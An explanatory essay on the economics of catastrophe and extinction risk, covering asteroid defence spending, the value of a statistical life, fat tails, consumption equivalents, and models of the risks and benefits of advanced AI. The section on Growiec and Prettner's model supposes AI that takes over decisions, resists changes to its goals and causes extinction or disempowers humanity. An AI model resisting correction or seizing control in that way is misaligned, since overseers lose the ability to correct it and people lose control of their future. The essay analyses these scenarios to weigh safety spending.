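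The US Congress told NASA in 2005 to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first gave it little money. Serious work on deflection began around 2015, and in 2022 the DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates that the US spent under $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, and rounds the total up to $3 billion.

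She starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 700,000 that an asteroid big enough to threaten civilization will strike. She then adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a "city-killer", multiplied by 2% because the United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. The total is about 2.4 in a million a year. She guesses that the programme has halved this risk, which is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,080 expected deaths avoided. Dividing $3 billion by 4,080 gives roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

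Chevalier offers two main explanations for the low figure, besides the temptation for each country to leave the spending to others. The public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Or people may be willing to pay a lot to prevent it but have trouble understanding very small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians to spend more. She cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA should not work on it. The poll fits the second explanation better, although respondents could call asteroid defence a priority without having to pay for it.

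Her calculation also treats every strike as though it would kill all 340 million Americans, and correcting this could remove most of the gap. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), an asteroid about 100 metres across destroys an area the size of a large city, and one that is one to two kilometres across destroys an area the size of California or France, or more if it lands in the ocean. Suppose instead that the smaller asteroid kills a million Americans and the larger one kills a quarter of the population. The programme then prevents about 610 expected deaths over the ten years, and the implied value rises to $4.9 million per life, only a third below the benchmark.

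The result is quite different again if we count only extinction. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* puts the chance of a strike by an object more than 10 kilometres across, which would probably cause extinction, at 0.0001% per century, or 1 in 100 million a year. Halving that risk for ten years saves 17 expected American lives, at $176 million each. This figure is as misleading as $0.75 million, since NASA did not spend the money only on objects of that size, and DART's target was only large enough to destroy a city. We therefore can't use asteroid spending to isolate what Americans would pay to avoid extinction.

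The guess that the programme halved the risk matters just as much. If the programme removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, every implied value would be five times as high. The ten-year horizon hardly matters, because maintaining the protection at $300 million a year gives about the same cost per life as Chevalier's original estimate.

Buyers may also pay less for something than they would have been willing to pay. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm might have been willing to pay $500. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming constant returns, so that every further dollar spent on asteroids buys the same reduction in risk, and acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if returns diminish. Returns probably do diminish, since the first telescopes and the first deflection test surely achieved more than the next ones will. Her calculation is good evidence that the US government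 has spent little on asteroids, but it only weakly supports the claim that Americans think extinction costs less than the sum of its deaths.

### Posner's two prices for extinction

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, had used similar arithmetic in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), but he chose a price for extinction and solved for the probability. He divided what the government spent on a danger by what the disaster would cost to get the probability implied by the spending. If that was far below scientists' estimates, the government was probably spending too little. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner calls the result only a clue, because even a very large danger does not justify more spending if more spending would not reduce it. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* raises the further objection that Posner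 counted only money aimed directly at each danger and ignored other spending that also protects people.

Posner priced extinction at $600 trillion and called this "extremely conservative". According to Parson, Posner took the 6 billion people then alive, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000, about a hundredth of the usual American VSL at the time. Posner argued for cutting the VSL to about that level whenever the risk was below one in a million, partly because wage studies do not cover such tiny risks and partly because people tend to ignore them.

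Parson finds none of this persuasive. People overestimate some tiny risks, especially unfamiliar or dreaded ones, and standard theory implies a nearly constant price per death for all risks below about 1 in 1,000, as in the table above. The cut also leads to an absurd result. Posner valued the deaths of 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity, from a smaller and likelier asteroid at $2 million each. The total is $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the deaths of everyone. In any case, the cut would apply to AI only if the risk were far smaller than most estimates.

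One of Posner's cases was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had considered a remote possibility that it would set off a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth, and Posner put the chance at 1 in 10 million a year. Parson calculated from Posner's figures that the collider had a net benefit of $400 million before counting this risk, and that the risk cost $500 million over the machine's life, so the project failed the test. At the ordinary VSL, the risk would have cost about $50 billion. Another team of physicists gave 1 in 500 million as an upper limit on the probability. At that probability and Posner's low price, the risk would have cost $10 million and the collider would have passed.

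Rheinberger and Treich report that Posner also gave a much higher value for preventing extinction in 2100, $336 quadrillion. He multiplied a future population of 12 billion by a VSL of $28 million, which he had raised to reflect the horror of extinction. The result is 560 times his low figure, and the $82 quadrillion from simple multiplication lies between the two. Posner based neither adjustment on measurement, so neither is a good reason to abandon simple multiplication.

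### Expected losses without a limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a more radical conclusion, which he called the dismal theorem. He showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite if the risk has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases.

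Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of normal for a year, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. With θ at 2, these falls reduce utility by 9, 99 and 999 units. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999. Each further step adds about 0.1, and the steps never end, so the expected loss is infinite. If each step were a hundred times less likely than the last instead of ten times, the tail would be thin and the expected loss would be about 0.1.

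Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people know little about a danger. Extreme events are rare, so analysts cannot learn how likely they are from limited data. An analyst who admits being unsure how widely outcomes might vary must give more weight to the extremes, and may still have to do so after collecting more data.

The infinity comes from treating deeper poverty as worse without limit. But a person living on a thousandth of $56,000 a year would starve, and a year of starvation cannot be worse for that person than death. If death is a loss of 180 units, the loss at any step is at most 180, and the total in the example falls to about 0.21. Weitzman used a bound of this kind. He had argued in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007) that a fat tail together with a high VSL could matter more than the discount rate. The bound makes the expected loss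 finite, but the size of that loss depends on where the bound is set. Raising the bound tenfold in the example increases the total from 0.21 to 0.31, and a fatter tail would make the increase larger.

To set a bound for the whole of society, Weitzman reasoned that a society paying to reduce its risk of destruction faces the same kind of choice as a person paying to reduce their risk of death. His bound is therefore open to the same doubts as multiplying the VSL by the population.

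William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, disputed the fat tail itself. Nordhaus (2010) argued that evidence about ancient climates puts a fairly high upper limit on how much the planet can warm in response to carbon dioxide. He also examined two databases of past collapses in consumption and found that their tails were not fat enough to produce an infinite loss. He still thought the theorem was a useful warning. His reply is less reassuring about AI, because there is no ancient record of AI to study and a history of disasters can include only those that humanity survived.

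Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the other half of the theorem, in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people become poorer. If that value has a limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, a thin-tailed risk with a 1% chance of the worst outcome is worse than a fat-tailed one with a 0.1% chance, if other outcomes are similar. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind the theorem than to its particulars.

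Pindyck's objection is strongest for extinction, where the worst outcome for people now alive is known. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, a 1% chance of extinction lowers each person's expected utility by the equivalent of 1.8 years of consumption, whether the tail is fat or thin. Jones's case for spending heavily on AI safety needs only a modest probability of extinction and an ordinary VSL. As Leigh notes, it does not rely on the dismal theorem.

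## Measuring the loss as a share of consumption

Another way to value a catastrophe is to ask what share of their consumption people would give up to avoid it. Economists call that share a consumption equivalent. The one in the previous section was for a single year, but most economists who study catastrophes use a permanent share, like a tax that people pay every year from now on.

Unlike a sum of VSLs, a consumption equivalent never exceeds what people have, and it works for large risks as well as small ones. It can also measure the loss when people survive but are worse off, which a price per death cannot do.

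### The formula

Suppose a person consumes the same amount every year, and let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. On Jones's figures, v is 4.5 for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live.

When θ is 1, economists use logarithmic ("log") utility. A year then brings the person v + ln(c) units of utility, where c is consumption as a fraction of its normal level. A normal year brings v, since ln(1) is zero, and death brings nothing. Someone who faces an immediate risk p of dying can expect (1 − p) × v for each remaining year. Someone who pays a share w to be safe gets v + ln(1 − w). The most the person will pay makes the two equal:

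ln(1 − w) = −p × v, so w = 1 − e^(−p × v)

The discount rate and the number of years left drop out, because they affect both sides equally. If θ is above 1, (1 − c^(1−θ)) ÷ (θ − 1) takes the place of ln(c), and the same steps give

w = 1 − [1 + (θ − 1) × p × v]^(−1/(θ − 1))

For a 10% risk, p × v is 0.45. The person would give up 36% of consumption with log utility and 31% with θ at 2. Other risks compare as follows:

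| Risk removed | Linear rule | Log utility | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 45% | 36% | 31% |
| 50% | 225% | 89% | 69% |
| 100% | 450% | 99% | 82% |

With θ at 2, someone who consumes $56,000 a year would pay about $17,400 a year to remove a 10% risk, or $695,000 over 40 years. That is about $7 million per expected death. When the same person had to pay within one year, the figure was $0.53 million per expected death, so most of the fall to that figure came from the one-year limit rather than the size of the risk.

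### Why the payments do not add up

Governments face more than one possible catastrophe. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin of the London School of Economics and Robert Pindyck, who criticised Weitzman's dismal theorem, study how a society should choose which to avert. They begin with an example that has only two dates, now and later.

In a simple example with two dates, now and later, consumption is 1 at each date unless a catastrophe strikes. Two catastrophes are certain to occur before the later date unless averted, and each halves consumption, so together they reduce it to a quarter. θ is 2 and there is no discounting, so welfare is −(1/c now + 1/c later). If society does nothing, welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. If it gives up a share w of consumption at both dates to avert one catastrophe, welfare is −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. If it averts both, welfare is −2/(1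 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60%. Society would therefore give up 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe but only 60% to avert both, because further sacrifices reduce welfare much more once it has already given up 40%.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. But society should carry out only one:

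| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

If only one of the catastrophes existed, society would pay 33% of consumption to avert it. The threat of the second catastrophe raises this to 40%, because it leaves people poorer later, and each lost dollar then matters more to them. An analyst who studies only one danger can therefore underestimate the benefit of averting it and also recommend more projects than society should take on.

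Martin and Pindyck then build a fuller model, in which catastrophes strike at random and can recur. They turn each project's benefit into utility terms, B = (1 − w)^(1−θ) − 1, and do the same for its cost τ, K = (1 − τ)^(1−θ) − 1. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Because benefits add while costs multiply, each extra project needs a larger benefit to justify its cost. Ranking the projects individually and choosing from the top can therefore select the wrong set. Suppose, with θ at 2, that society would pay 50% of consumption to avert one catastrophe at a cost of 33%, and 37.5% to avert each of two others at a cost of 20% each. The large project scores 1.33, the highest of any single project, and all three together score 1.37. The two smaller projects together score 1.41 without the large one, so society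 does best to avert the two smaller catastrophes and not the worst one.

With log utility, the complication disappears, and every project whose benefit exceeds its cost is worth doing. Giving up 10% of consumption then reduces utility by the same amount whether people are rich or poor, so paying for one project does not increase the utility lost by paying for the next.

Martin and Pindyck also try the method on seven real dangers, from pandemics to earthquakes, using numbers they stress are rough. With θ at 2, the amounts society would pay to avert each danger on its own sum to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to avert all seven. It should avert all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With θ at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Their list doesn't include AI, nuclear war or asteroids.

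How much this matters for AI depends on the cost of the safety programme. A $100 billion programme would take about 0.5% of American consumption. That is too little to make other projects noticeably more painful, so an ordinary cost-benefit test is adequate. A programme that took a fifth of consumption would have to compete with pandemic defence and everything else. Many small programmes can together create the same problem. In one of their examples, averting each catastrophe is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, and with θ at 2 society should stop after averting 17 of them.

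The same model also applies to partial reductions in risk, which matter because no safety programme is likely to remove all of the risk from AI. If society would pay 60% of consumption to eliminate a danger, it would pay 43% to halve its frequency (with θ = 2). People would pay more for the first half of the reduction than for the second because they have given up less consumption when they pay for the first.

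### Deaths as lost consumption

These calculations treat a catastrophe as a fall in consumption, but a pandemic mostly kills people and may leave the survivors about as rich as before. In their 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck simply multiply the share of people killed by five, so a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people counts as a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) properly works out how to convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption.

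When θ is above 1, death can't be modeled as zero consumption, because the utility function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, making a single death infinitely bad. Setting utility to zero at death also fails. With θ at 2, a normal year has a utility of −1, so death would look like an improvement. If death is instead counted as a loss of one unit, it looks less bad than a fall to a quarter of normal consumption, which would lower utility by three units, yet most people would far rather live on a quarter of their income than die.

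They use the VSL instead. If it is s times lifetime consumption, a death is as bad as a permanent fall in that person's consumption to a share

ε = [1 + s × (θ − 1)]^(−1/(θ − 1))

of its normal level. This is the formula at the start of this section, with the risk set at 100% and s in place of v. Estimates of s run from 3 to 10, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. With θ at 2, ε is then 12.5%. An event that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in consumption for everybody, and one that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% fall.

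They mainly apply their method to pandemics. They assume a 2% chance each year of one that kills about 4% of people on average, as the 1918 flu did in the United States, and set θ at 3. Society would then give up about 10% of its consumption every year to be free of pandemics, or 18% if the chance were 4% a year. More than a third of each figure comes from the background risk of deep recessions. As with other catastrophes, the amounts for pandemics and recessions can't simply be added together. With a 2% chance of a pandemic, society would give up 23% to be rid of recessions alone and less than 31% to be rid of both.

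Martin and Pindyck justify using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They accept that adding up VSLs overstates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake, but find that averting pandemics is still worth 4% to 9% of consumption if s is only 2 or 3. A 10% risk of extinction is far larger than the risks in any wage study. For the extreme case, they cite Hugonnier and colleagues, who used American data on health and insurance spending to estimate a VSL of $8.4 million but calculated that a person would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death. This supports the idea that willingness to pay levels off as the risk grows.

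### Abundance or extinction

Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business have applied consumption equivalents to AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.

They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. If it arrives and takes over the important decisions, growth rises to between 5% and 40%. They mainly expect 20% to 30%, based on past growth in computing power. They assume that such growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. That assumption is debatable, and it may overstate how closely AI's benefits are tied to its risks.

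What follows a takeover depends on the AI's goals. If they fit human welfare and people can still correct them, the result is lasting abundance. If they don't fit, humanity dies at once. The AI may also begin with suitable goals but resist changes to them, and then extinction comes later, for example when some pollutant from its factories turns out to be lethal. Growiec and Prettner write the total probability as

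p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that people cannot correct them later. If each is 50%, the total is 19%.

The planner adds up utility over all future years. Each year's utility is discounted at the rate of pure time preference (ρ) and multiplied by the chance that humanity is still alive. Utility is

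u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. Utility is zero at subsistence and zero after extinction. Growiec and Prettner work with the utility of an average person, though a planner who cares about total numbers can use the same results by subtracting population growth from ρ. They repeat the calculation for θ of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2 and for ρ of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5%.

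For log utility and an immediate risk p, the answer has a simple form:

w = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ))

Here C₀ is today's consumption and g is growth under AI. The value of a year of life is ln C₀, and g/ρ is an addition for the wealth that people would miss. The results imply a C₀ of about 47,000, so ln C₀ is 10.8. With growth of 30% and ρ at 3%, g/ρ is 10, and removing a 10% risk is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever. For other growth and discount rates, the planner would give up these shares to remove the same 10% risk:

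| Growth under AI | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 87% | 76% | 72% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 85% |

So the payment is roughly 70% of yearly consumption or more in every case, much higher than the 36% in the first table for the same risk and log utility. Valuing a year of life at 10.8 years of consumption instead of 4.5 would alone raise the share to 66%. The rest of the increase comes from growth, which makes the future more valuable and the sacrifice more temporary. At 30% growth, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would return to today's standard of living in about seven years.

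Delay makes the discount rate far more important. These are the shares for other dangers, again with log utility and growth of 30%:

| Danger removed | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | over 99.9% | 92% | 27% |
| 10% risk now, then a 10% risk after 50 years | 99.9% | 94% | 85% |
| 1% risk now, then a 1% risk after 50 years | 52% | 25% | 18% |

Growiec and Prettner associate the last row with Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger, and conclude that even on his view a planner would pay at least 10% of consumption. This is a mistake, because the 1% risks apply only once AI has taken over, and the probabilities they assign to LeCun imply just a 0.5% chance of a takeover. Including that chance lowers the 25% in the table to about 0.14%, which is still some $27 billion a year for the United States.

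### A ceiling on utility

Growiec and Prettner also ask, as Jones did before them, what immediate risk of extinction the planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30% instead of 1.75%. With ρ at 3%, the planner would accept a risk of 45% under log utility, 0.28% when θ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when θ is 2. When θ is 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

This is because when θ is above 1, utility u(C) never rises above 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. That ceiling is 2 when θ is 1.5 and 1 when θ is 2. Abundance can therefore add at most the difference between today's utility and the ceiling, while extinction takes away all utility. When θ is 1 or less, utility is unbounded, so a rich enough future can outweigh a large chance of extinction.

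How small that gap is depends on C₀. If today's consumption is 47,000 times subsistence, people already have 99.5% of the maximum utility when θ is 1.5 and 99.998% when θ is 2, so AI can add almost nothing. But a C₀ of 47,000 implies that life becomes as bad as death only when a person's consumption falls from today's $56,000 a year to little more than $1. It also implies a very strange value for a year of life once θ is above 1. The value is about $600,000 with log utility, very close to the HHS figure of $611,000, but it rises to $24 million when θ is 1.5 and $2.6 billion when θ is 2.

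We can instead hold the value of a year of life at $600,000 and adjust subsistence to fit:

| θ | Risk accepted, Growiec and Prettner | Their implied value of a life-year | Risk accepted at $600,000 per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | $600,000 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | $24 million | 10% |
| 2 | 0.001% | $2.6 billion | 5% |

A higher θ still makes the planner more cautious, but by a factor of about ten instead of tens of thousands. The extreme caution in the published results comes mostly from the choice of C₀.

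Willingness to pay is high whether or not utility has a ceiling. The ceiling mainly affects whether to build the technology at all. Growiec and Prettner give no table for θ above 1, where utility has a ceiling, because the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly all consumption to make it safe. With a life-year valued at $600,000, growth of 30% and ρ at 3%, removing a 10% risk is worth 96% of consumption when θ is 1.5 and 93% when it is 2.

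### One person's caution and humanity's

Economists estimate θ from individual choices, such as how people spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner warn that using the same number for humanity's attitude to extinction is "uncharted territory" and urge caution about the results. Someone who dislikes uneven spending may not be equally averse to existential risk, and it is unclear how to combine the attitudes of billions of people. More general utility functions can separate the two attitudes, but Growiec and Prettner leave that for later work.

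People may also reasonably accept more risk for themselves than for the species. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that having children partly insures against one's own death, while nothing insures against extinction. They find that extinction risk makes people more impatient, since there may be no future to save for, and this weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. In their later paper, they allow for this by trying higher values of ρ. A higher ρ captures the impatience, but it always lowers the amount a society would pay to prevent extinction. It therefore cannot represent a society that dreads extinction more than ordinary death, which should pay more to prevent it.

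A few company heads and political leaders may make the decisions. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to gamble, and treat a θ of 1 or less as partly accounting for their influence. Such a value may help predict what will happen, but it is a poor guide to what the public would pay, because the leaders would be gambling with everyone else's lives.

### Survival under AI control

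Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, as "doom" alongside extinction. They give it no separate figure and set the survivors' utility to zero. This overstates the loss if the survivors' lives would still be worth living, and understates it if their lives would be worse than death, a possibility the model excludes because utility never falls below zero.

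A consumption equivalent can account better for life under AI control if the analyst is willing to say how bad that life would be. Suppose it would be as bad as permanently losing half of one's consumption. With log utility, this lowers utility by 0.69 units a year, compared with 4.5 for death in the first example. Removing a 10% chance of it is then worth 6.7% of consumption, compared with 36% for a 10% chance of death. If half of humanity died in the takeover and the rest lived under AI control, removing a 10% chance of that outcome would be worth 23% of consumption, or 20% if the analyst counted only the deaths.

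The choice of θ strongly affects how bad the worst outcomes look. With v at 4.5 and log utility (θ = 1), life becomes as bad as death when consumption falls to 1.1% of normal, or about $600 a year for an average American. With θ at 2, the threshold is 18%, or about $10,000 a year. Billions of people live on less than $10,000 a year and do not wish to die, so a θ of 2 probably exaggerates how bad extreme poverty would be.

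The hardest number to estimate is the share of consumption people would give up to keep control of their own affairs. People under AI control might even be richer than they are now, and would then lose only their freedom. Researchers cannot infer the value of that freedom from wages, because no employer offers extra pay for permanently giving up self-government. They could ask about it in surveys, but the answers would probably depend heavily on the survey's description of life under AI.

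## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

Removing a 10% risk of extinction may be worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, but that figure leaves out whatever gains AI would bring if everyone survived. The simplest way to weigh those gains against the danger is to find the break-even risk, the one-time chance of extinction at which people would be indifferent between AI and no AI.

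Let W₀ be people's welfare without AI and W₁ their welfare with AI if all goes well, and count welfare after extinction as zero. AI that carries a chance p of extinction is then worth (1 − p) × W₁. People break even when that equals W₀:

break-even p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

If AI would make the future a quarter better, for example, people should accept a risk of up to 20%.

### Ten percent growth or extinction

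In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates both welfare figures from a few assumptions. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, as it has in the United States for 150 years, and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10% a year, unless the AI kills everyone at the start. People discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying, so each year counts for about 2% less than the one before. Jones values a year of life at six times yearly consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), more than the 4.5 times he uses in later work.

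With log utility, a year's utility is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Added up over the whole future at a discount rate of 2%, welfare is

W = 6/0.02 + g/0.02²

where g is the growth rate. That comes to 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the break-even risk is 36%. With θ at 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c, and

W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

This comes to 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the break-even risk is only 4.9%.

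The units are years of today's consumption, so we can convert them to dollars. A life worth 325 years of consumption is worth $13 million, close to the official American values. Successful AI would add about $667,000 per person, and each percentage point of extinction risk would reduce that gain by about $137,000. A 1% risk therefore leaves a net gain of $530,000 per person, and a 10% risk leaves a net loss of $700,000.

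Jones also tries an AI that halves the death rate, and one that makes consumption infinite on the first day. The break-even risks are:

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In a 2025 talk, Jones put the acceptable extinction risk at 33% for log utility, "2% or less" for a θ of 2 or 3, and 25% even for a θ of 3 if AI halves mortality. The "2% or less" fits a θ of 3 but is too low for a θ of 2. The 33% comes from a different calculation, in which society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction, so society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

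With log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of a year of life rises from six to ten times a year's consumption. That takes 40 years, during which the 1% annual risk of extinction accumulates to 33%. With θ at 2, the value of life reaches ten after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, whatever θ is, because the expected loss of life would be worth 12% of a year's consumption, more than the 10% gained from growth.

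### Why the answer falls from 35% to 5%

The ceiling on utility explains most of the fall. With θ at 2, the ceiling here is 7 units of utility a year, and the average American already gets 6. Ordinary growth would close half of the remaining gap in 35 years, so AI mostly brings those gains sooner. With log utility there is no ceiling, and AI doubles consumption every seven years, with each doubling worth as much as the last.

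The growth rate matters much less than θ. If AI raised growth to 5% instead of 10%, the break-even risk would fall from 36% to 18% with log utility and from 4.9% to 3.2% with θ at 2. Growth of 10% may well be too high an estimate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones expects "weak links", the tasks that machines do not speed up, to hold growth back. A higher value of life also lowers the break-even risk. With the Department of Health and Human Services' value for a life-year, about 11 years of consumption, the risk is 25% with log utility and 2.8% with θ at 2.

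Poorer people should accept more risk, because they have more to gain from growth and their lives are worth fewer years of consumption. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average breaks even at a 10% extinction risk, and someone who consumes twice the average at 2.4%. By this reasoning, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

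### Cancer and AI as causes of death

When θ is 2 or more, nearly all of the case for taking a large risk comes from medicine. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, a person's expected remaining years rise by a third, from 50 to 67, and people would accept a one-in-four risk of extinction for that gain. With θ at 2, halving mortality gives a break-even risk of 26% even if growth stays at 2%, and faster growth adds only three percentage points.

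In this model, extra consumption has diminishing returns but extra years of life do not. For someone who cares only about their own survival, death from cancer and death from AI are the same loss, so only the total chance of dying matters. They would accept a 0.5% yearly chance of dying from illness and a 0.4% chance of dying from AI in place of a 1% chance of dying from illness, because the total falls to 0.9%. Jones concedes that many people would not treat human extinction as equivalent to the same expected number of separate deaths, and that they might want a lower cutoff.

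A doubling of life expectancy is a lot to assume, but smaller gains would also raise the break-even risk. With θ at 2, it would rise from 4.9% to 10% if AI prevented a tenth of all deaths, and to 15% if AI prevented a fifth. Several of the probability estimates described earlier are between 5% and 20%, so for many people the decision depends on how much medical progress they expect.

The medical gains justify extra extinction risk only if they require the dangerous kind of AI. Jones asks in his slides whether developers should concentrate on narrow systems, such as ones for medical research. If such systems could halve mortality without any risk of extinction, the choice would be between long lives with ordinary growth and long lives with fast growth, and the break-even risk for the dangerous system would drop back to 4.3%.

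### The case for waiting

A break-even risk compares building AI now with never building it, but society could also build it later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until AI can't be made any safer and do the calculation then. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause. After he corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was sometimes the best choice in the model.

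Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason to go slowly that does not depend on risk aversion or safety research. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

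In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the affected sectors are stuck with the technology after a disaster, and the harm is one to five times what they produce. The best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

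A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they make the harm proportional to the technology's power, so a disaster grows as fast as the benefits would have. At their discount rate of 4%, harm that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. A short delay sacrifices little, because most of the benefits are far in the future. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, so nobody should take it as a forecast. If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

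Private firms would adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, as when a social media company profits from disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman would impose a corrective tax on use, at a different rate in each sector. If the government cannot set separate taxes, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

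Acemoglu and Lensman's argument suits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction. They assume society learns about the danger over time, even if it barely uses the technology. But years without a catastrophe from weak AI systems are poor evidence about strong ones, and the first clear sign that a system can kill everyone might come too late to help. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early experiments in a few sectors may be better if people learn mainly by using a technology.

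### The case for speed

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the investment firm Situational Awareness, argue that slowing technological progress can increase the total risk of catastrophe. They assume that each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage in which that chance is 1% a year. If the stage lasts 30 years, the total risk is 26%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 15 years and the total risk is 14%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because a 1% yearly risk that never ends makes catastrophe certain eventually.

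Faster growth helps only if safer times are ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect them. As people get richer, they will give up a larger share of their consumption for safety. If θ is high enough, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists find for pollution.

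In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Jones's model is one of these, since AI is its only source of extinction risk. If humanity also faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, and successful AI would remove that risk, the break-even risk with θ at 2 would roughly double, from 4.9% to 9.6%. But AI might increase those other dangers instead.

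The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If each new experiment carries a separate risk of disaster, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. According to the 2025 version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), hurrying even increases the total if the risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Building the first superintelligent system looks more like such an experiment than like a stage to hurry through, although a world full of badly secured AI systems would be such a stage.

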